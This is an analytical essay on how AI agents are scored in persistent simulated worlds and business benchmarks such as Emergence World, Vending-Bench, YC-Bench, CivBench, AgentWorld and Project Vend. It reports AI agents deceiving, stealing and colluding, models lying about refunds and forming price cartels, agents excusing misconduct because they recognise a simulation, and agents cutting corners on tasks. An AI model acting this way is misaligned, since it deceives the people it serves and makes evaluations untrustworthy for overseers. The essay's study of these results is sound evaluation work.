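A *persistent world* is a simulated environment that keeps its history and has no natural end or agreed winning condition. By contrast, a robot trial might end when a carrot is on a plate or time runs out, and the next trial starts afresh. In a persistent world, evaluators have to decide what to count and when to stop, and both decisions can change which agents look best.

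A persistent world also produces less independent evidence than its size suggests. A theft on day 2 may start a feud that is still going on day 15, and every agent is part of the other agents' environment, much as the other six players are in Diplomacy. If the outcomes of agents in the same world have correlation $\rho$, then $m$ agents tell an evaluator about as much as

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

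independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or fewer than two.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, with New York's weather and real news. They had over 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, paying, stealing and punching. Some tools worked only in certain places, so an agent had to go to the town hall to vote. A proposal that won 70% of the votes took effect and could change the rules or punish an agent. Agents died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them.

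The researchers set up five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four of them each used a different language model to run all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four models. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New constitutional articles | Buildings visited by at least three agents |
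|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 | 32 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout | 5 | 12 | 94% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Many | 4 | 0 | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | 15 | 100% |

Akkil and colleagues don't combine their eleven indicators into one score, and the results support that choice. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, nearly all by agents who begged for credits while they still had some. The mixed world led on exploration although seven of its ten agents died. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes but also did little else.

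Artificial worlds also make deception easier to count, because the software logs everything. A language model first flagged possible deceptions, and the researchers compared these with the logs and credit records. Of 28 flags in the mixed world, 12 were confirmed, seven were wrong and nine were impossible to check. Some of the wrong flags were truthful reports of another agent's theft. An evaluator who relied on the language model alone would have counted 28 deceptions, more than twice the number confirmed.

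### The same model in different company

Agents with the same underlying model behaved differently in the mixed world. The table gives crimes as a share of all actions.

| Model | Uniform world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Only Grok's change is large. Claude's increase comes from three crimes by one agent. Gemini's decrease is small compared with the differences among its three agents in the mixed world, whose rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The first two agents committed 216 of that world's 237 crimes.

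Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok agents adapted to a mostly law-abiding majority, but they describe the Claude agents in the same world as living among a high-violation majority. The counts fit the first description better, though the drop could have other explanations. If Grok agents mainly fight when another Grok agent provokes them, three of them would fight less than ten would, even if none had learned to behave better.

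The researchers ran each configuration several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time. But their figures come from one run per world, which they chose as representative, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. If the population made no difference, the uniform world would still have the higher crime rate half the time in a comparison of one run of each kind. With three runs of each, all three uniform worlds would rank above all three mixed ones by chance one time in 20, and with four, one time in 70. A tenfold gap is more convincing than a ranking alone, but how much more depends on how much runs of the same world vary, which we can't estimate from a single run.

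Claims that a population is safe need even more runs. If all $n$ runs end well, the 95% lower confidence limit on the probability of a good ending is

$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

That is 37% after three runs and 74% after ten. It takes 59 good runs in a row to reach 95%.

Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the first week might be enough to predict how a world ends, since the five crime curves had separated by then. To test this, they would have to make predictions for new worlds. Crime in the mixed world rose rapidly and then levelled off. They think the levelling off may reflect growing restraint, but it may also reflect how few agents were left alive.

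### Money as the score

Evaluations with no winner often score agents by money instead. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and has it run a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. The model emails suppliers, sets prices and tells a helper program to restock the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and chooses each product's normal price and sales, and how strongly sales react to price changes. The score is the sum of the model's cash, any money still in the machine and unsold stock at cost.

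Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing but still ended with at least $476, because the run stopped before many daily fees had accumulated. That was more than GPT-4o's average of $335, although GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items per run. In its highest-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of using the stock it had in storage, and the unsold stock counted towards its score.

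The length of the run also affected the results. All the models became less active after about 120 simulated days. o3-mini did well early on, but then its net worth stalled and fell, so a shorter test would have made it look better. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which a model's memory filled up.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later version, which scores agents only on their money balance after a full simulated year. The developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, which is a rough upper reference point, not a computed optimum. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, about an eighth of Andon Labs' estimate.

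*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 achieved its score partly by lying to a customer about a refund and deceiving suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a version where several models compete, Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Dishonesty can therefore raise the score, though it doesn't guarantee a high one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and ended with a lower balance. But Claude Fable 5, which lied and colluded again, also scored below Opus 4.7.

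*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a different business and scores the model by its final bank balance. The model runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. About a third of its clients offer jobs that at least triple in size once the model accepts them. The model can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients to avoid.

Twelve models each had three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 $1.21 million, but one of the Opus runs ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged $1.53 million. With that much variation between runs, a $60,000 lead means little. But the top three models took notes much more often than most of the others and accepted far fewer trap jobs, which is some evidence that the final balance reflects planning.

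But Gemini 3 Flash came fifth, with a balance of $394,000, by repeating the same four commands every turn and taking almost no notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down correct rules, ignored them and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. The balance also depends on the memory setting. When He and colleagues let models see 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's balance more than doubled, while GPT-5.4 did worse.

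He and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that always takes the best-paid job, but not with any real company. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *AutoVend* by fitting their simulator to sales records from 99 real vending machines and checking it against eight later weeks of sales at 67 machines. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. For weekly sales at individual machines, the error was 47%, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the average of the previous four weeks.

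This is good evidence about customers, but only at normal prices and for shelves that human operators had stocked. Shi and colleagues assumed how customers respond to price changes, and under their assumptions a 10% increase makes a product 20% to 28% less attractive, depending on the location. Since the models set the prices, an error in these assumptions could change which strategy wins. Four of the five models earned less than a rule-based program in the simulator, and nobody has tested whether they would on real machines.

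### Progress within a long game

Civilization V does have a winner, but a game with eight players takes hundreds of turns to produce one. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, therefore score the whole course of the game. They trained a neural network on positions from earlier games to estimate each player's chance of winning, using technology, population, military strength and other features. If $p_t$ is a player's estimated chance on turn $t$ of a game with $T$ turns, the player's standing is an average that gives later turns more weight:

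$$\frac{\sum_t (t/T)\,p_t}{\sum_t (t/T)}.$$

Later estimates count more, so estimates of 10%, 20% and 60% at three evenly spaced points, the last at the end of the game, give 38% instead of the plain average of 30%. Chen and colleagues compare each player with the strongest one in the game, adjust for each player's civilisation, and convert the results into Elo ratings.

Chen and colleagues could check the estimates against the winners of games the network hadn't trained on. The estimates became more accurate as games progressed, as expected. They predicted winners better than the game's own score, which predicts military victories but is poor at predicting the other three kinds. Still, in 26.5% of games the eventual winner didn't have the highest standing, and Chen and colleagues corrected the standings to put the winner first. Seven estimators produced similar ratings, with an average rank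 correlation of 0.925. But all seven learned from the same games, so they may share errors.

A language model could raise its standing by pursuing whatever the network associates with winning, even if that didn't help it win. The built-in AI also handles much of the play, since it moves the units while the language model sets the strategy. A player that chose technologies and policies at random was rated 1,339, against 1,500 for the full built-in AI. At that gap, the random player would finish ahead of the full built-in AI about 28% of the time.

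The surrounding software matters too. In one setup, a weaker language model summarised the situation before each decision.

| Model | Standard report | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,497 | 1,398 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,436 | 1,503 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1,421 | 1,496 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from first to last of the three, though Chen and colleagues warn that its ratings may not have settled. The check against real winners supports the measure of progress, but it doesn't show that the ratings would carry over to another setup, let alone another game.

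### Counting useful collaboration

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes up for the lack of a winning condition by setting tasks inside a large role-playing game. Teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills have 25 to 55 rounds to complete a task, such as crafting a staff for a wizard, and a program checks whether they succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the 100 main tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%.

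A second score measures the share of the team's actions that helped complete the task. A language model starts from the action that completed the task and works backwards, marking every earlier action that helped. If $C$ is the set of marked actions and $T$ the set of all actions, the score is $|C|/|T|$, or zero if the team fails the task. In the staff task, 12 of 27 actions helped, for a score of 44%.

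Failed tasks count as zero in these averages. Shu and colleagues say that less than a third of actions contributed to success even for the best model, which averaged 0.320, but the share was 57% to 65% in the tasks that teams completed. Claude Haiku 4.5's average of 0.294 is its 45% success rate multiplied by the 65.3% share of useful actions in those successes. Models therefore rank in mostly the same order on collaboration as on success.

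One person checked 84 of the language model's judgments and agreed with 82% of them, and three different judges ranked the agents in the same order. These checks support the labels, but they don't show that a team with a high score would collaborate well elsewhere. The score can also rise without better teamwork. If the team in the staff task split one useful transfer of logs into ten smaller ones, its score would rise from 44% to 58%, because 21 of 36 actions would then count as useful. A team of three in which one agent did all the useful work would still score about a third.

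Shu and colleagues also ran simpler versions, apparently on about 35 of the tasks. A single agent with everyone's skills and items completed 28.6%, and a team that couldn't talk completed 22.9%. These runs are better evidence than the collaboration score that communication matters, because they vary the communication and measure whether the task gets done.

### The simulated vending machine and the real shop

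Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the closest thing to a real-world check on any of these worlds, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, which had built Vending-Bench, restocked the shelves.

| | Vending-Bench, first version | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
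| Models | Nine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A sales formula | Anthropic employees, who could bargain by chat |
| Suppliers | Emails written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs, acting as the wholesaler |
| Result | Net worth, five runs per model | Net value over time, one shop |

Some failures appeared in both the simulation and the shop. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly thought an order had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. In the shop, Claude told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee, said it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. The simulation had given some warning that a model could lose track of the facts and then escalate.

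The failures that cost the shop money were mostly different. Customers talked Claude into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench couldn't ask for a discount, so more runs would not have shown how easily a model gives one.

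Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines that used six language models. None made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Later models did the opposite in the simulation, where they withheld refunds, but this contrast might come from the change of models rather than the setting.

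In the second phase of the shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, but it had also added better search, customer records and purchase costs that the model could always see. Prompts now made the model check prices and delivery times before it answered, and a second AI agent joined as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. Customers had also grown tired of asking for deals. These results therefore don't show how much the newer models contributed.

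Unlike the robot studies, the published vending results don't include a set of models that ran both the simulated and real businesses with the same tools, so we can't calculate a correlation. The real shops show that the simulation left out something important, and Anthropic writes that simulations "only get you so far". Vending-Bench 2 has since added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

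*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. More locations would allow a proper comparison if several models took turns running the same shops. If each new shop gets a new model and new tools, the results will be as hard to interpret as those of the second phase.

### When a model takes the world for a test

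A model may also behave differently because it realises that the customers aren't real. Opus 4.6 apparently indicated during the vending test that it knew it was in a simulation, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its written reasoning, Fable 5 argued that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

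In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten. Andon Labs thinks Fable 5 often makes excuses because it is aware of the simulation. But the model might have colluded anyway and used the simulation as a justification. To find out, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without clues that it is artificial.

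If the awareness does cause the behaviour, a simulated balance could overstate what the model would earn in a real business, where it might pay refunds. The simulation would also exaggerate how dishonest the model is elsewhere. A test that a model recognises as a safety check could instead understate its dishonesty, because the model might behave better than usual.

An agent's mistaken assumptions about the test itself can also affect its results. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the AI company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of room in its memory, even if it had plenty left. In a year-long simulation, this behavior could be mistaken for poor business judgment.

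Real shops don't entirely avoid the problem. Andon Labs put its machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, where people usually tried to trick each agent several times a day. The company acknowledges that this makes the test somewhat less realistic, and says it may move to less hostile settings if models start to notice how unusual their situation is.
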